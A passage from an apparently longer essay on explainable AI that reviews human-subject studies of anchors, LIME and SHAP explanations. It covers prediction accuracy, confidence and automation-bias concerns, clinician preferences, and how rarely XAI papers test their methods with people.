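Ribeiro and colleagues tested this second question in their 2018 paper on anchors, the rules that keep a prediction the same with high probability. Their 26 participants were students with some training in machine learning. Each student looked at ten predictions from a model and guessed its output for ten new cases, then guessed again after seeing one explanation and again after seeing two. Each student did this with a model that predicted income and a model that predicted reoffending, using anchors for one and LIME for the other. The students also predicted how a third model would answer questions about two images.

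Ribeiro and colleagues asked the students to guess only when they were very confident, and otherwise to answer "I don't know". In each table cell, the first figure is for LIME and the second is for anchors. The last column is the product of the two before it, which estimates the share of all cases that students predicted correctly.

| Model | Explanations seen | Seconds per prediction | Cases answered | Correct when answered | Correct, of all cases |
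|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 28.5, 13.0 | 89%, 43% | 68%, 100% | 61%, 43% |
| Income | 2 | 37.8, 10.5 | 79%, 62% | 90%, 87% | 71%, 54% |
| Reoffending | 1 | 24.6, 14.4 | 55%, 25% | 98%, 98% | 54%, 24% |
| Reoffending | 2 | 24.4, 19.2 | 63%, 45% | 73%, 96% | 46%, 43% |
| First image | 1 | 8.6, 5.4 | 72%, 32% | 58%, 93% | 41%, 30% |
| Second image | 1 | 11.1, 3.7 | 54%, 27% | 76%, 99% | 41%, 27% |

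Students were faster with anchors in every comparison and usually made fewer mistakes on the questions they answered. Without any explanation, they were right 55 per cent of the time on questions about income and 83 per cent on questions about reoffending. Afterwards, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors.

Anchors also made the students much more cautious. They answered fewer cases than with LIME in every comparison, and they correctly predicted a smaller share of all cases. This makes sense because an anchor states the conditions under which it applies and gives no guidance elsewhere, while LIME gives weights that a student can apply to any case, rightly or wrongly. Anchors are therefore better when a wrong guess would do harm, and LIME may be better when any reasonable guess is useful.

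The experiment didn't compare anchors with Shapley values, which usually differ from LIME's scores. SHAP scores also lack conditions specifying where else they apply, so students might well overextend them too, but the experiment didn't test this.

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) compared 22 people who used SHAP with 24 who used LIME. Of the SHAP users, 15 identified a case's true class, but they often failed to predict the model's output. LIME users more often noticed that the model had misclassified a case. The groups were small, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to use explanations to catch errors, because a person can know the right answer without knowing what the model will do.

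The researchers also asked what the model would predict from one feature alone and from two. In general, SHAP scores don't determine these predictions. In the loan example, high income has the largest score, but high income alone leads to a rejection.

### Making decisions with SHAP scores

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) measured how well people handled alerts with and without SHAP, and found no significant difference (p = 0.76). The estimated odds of success were 1.13 times as high with SHAP, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.49 to 2.61, so the experiment was too small to rule out either a large benefit or serious harm. In a pretest, people had assigned their own contribution values to the features, and these agreed with SHAP in most cases. Agreement with intuition, the standard that Lundberg and Lee used, therefore did not measurably improve performance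 on the task.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. Its 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 case reviews across five datasets covering credit, income, maternal health and real financial transactions. For each case, the participant saw the model's risk score and decided whether there was a risk. Some reviews had no explanation, and the others showed one of eight versions of Shapley values, always in the same layout. Each participant worked under several conditions, in random order and without knowing which version was on screen.

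The table gives odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a value of 1 means the same result as with no explanation. For clarity ratings, 1 is the average over all the explanations. The scores came from a neural network trained to imitate KernelSHAP, and the last column shows how often the network and KernelSHAP agreed on the most important feature.

| How absent features get their values | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Same top feature |
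|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 90% |
| Baseline of means | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 83% |
| Uniform draws | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 86% |
| Marginal, drawn together | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 80% |
| Marginal, drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 82% |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 63% |
| Altered inputs with a chosen output | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 53% |
| Real records with chosen outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 90% |

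None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, but several raised confidence. The intervals are still compatible with modest effects on accuracy. If analysts were right 80 per cent of the time without explanations, the best result in the table, 1.19, would raise this to 83 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 77 to 87.

The two versions that raised people's confidence most were also the ones the network imitated worst. Its top feature matched KernelSHAP's in only 63 per cent of cases for one version and 53 per cent for the other. People's confidence is therefore a poor sign that an explanation is correct.

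Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a severe risk of automation bias, which means trusting a machine's output too readily. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a good reason to worry about this, but to demonstrate automation bias, they would need to show that analysts accepted more wrong scores when they saw explanations. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, so they had no obvious interest in finding that explanations don't help.

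Analysts in the same study also tended to be less confident when a few features received most of the credit. This gives some reason to doubt that shorter explanations are easier to use, which supporters of sufficient subsets often assume. However, the analysts saw only Shapley scores, so the study did not test subsets directly.

Explanations can change how often people follow a model without making their decisions more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants decided cases from a census dataset and a student dataset with help from an AI prediction. The type of explanation affected how often they followed the AI (p = 0.03) but had no significant effect on how often they were right (p = 0.44). A language model wrote the explanations, so this is only indirect evidence about Shapley values.

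### What clinicians prefer

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and one other doctor in Germany. All 15 considered the same patient, whose laboratory results led a model to predict a high risk of worsening heart failure. They compared a SHAP chart, an anchor, and a table of changes that would alter the prediction. Twelve ranked SHAP first, and ten ranked the anchor last.

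Part of this preference may come from the presentation. SHAP appeared as a coloured bar chart, which ten participants praised, while the anchor was a line of text. Ten also thought the anchor told them little they didn't already know. Yet 11 participants commented positively on the anchor's usefulness and two negatively, compared with ten positively and four negatively for SHAP. Seven were unsure what the SHAP values meant until an interviewer explained them.

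Ten participants said that SHAP's explanation matched their own clinical reasoning. This is reassuring if the model is right, but an explanation that confirms what a doctor already believes may make it harder to notice a mistake. The interviews didn't test for this effect, because nobody made a treatment decision or tried to detect an error. Haas and colleagues describe the study as exploratory.

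Surveys of trust have the same limitation. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read reports that a language model wrote based on SHAP. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The researchers didn't test whether the reports improved diagnoses, and they say the survey is not a clinical validation.

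Other kinds of explanation have sometimes improved decisions. Haas and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists who saw heat maps made more accurate diagnoses than radiologists who saw only the model's output. But those with heat maps were less likely to overrule the model when it was wrong. A systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, summarised in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, found that explanations sometimes raised clinicians' trust, sometimes lowered it and sometimes had no effect.

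None of these studies compares the decisions people make using Shapley scores with those they make using sufficient subsets. A fair experiment would explain the same model both ways, present both explanations with equal care, and include predictions for which the two emphasise different features. It would then measure how well people predict the model's output on new cases and catch its errors.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

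Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. They checked by hand the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". Of these, 128 tested their method on people, or 0.7 per cent of the 18,254. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers work, that the team had expected 30 or 40 per cent.

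The true share of papers that test explanations with people is probably well above 0.7 per cent. The search terms didn't include "user study", one of the most common names for this kind of test, and the team didn't check the other 18,001 papers. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would leave the share at only 7 per cent. But they also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences in which one in five tested explanations with users. The two surveys cover different sets of papers, but such a large gap suggests that the keyword search missed many studies.

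Even among the 128 papers, the tests were often weak. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. In many, participants only said whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative.
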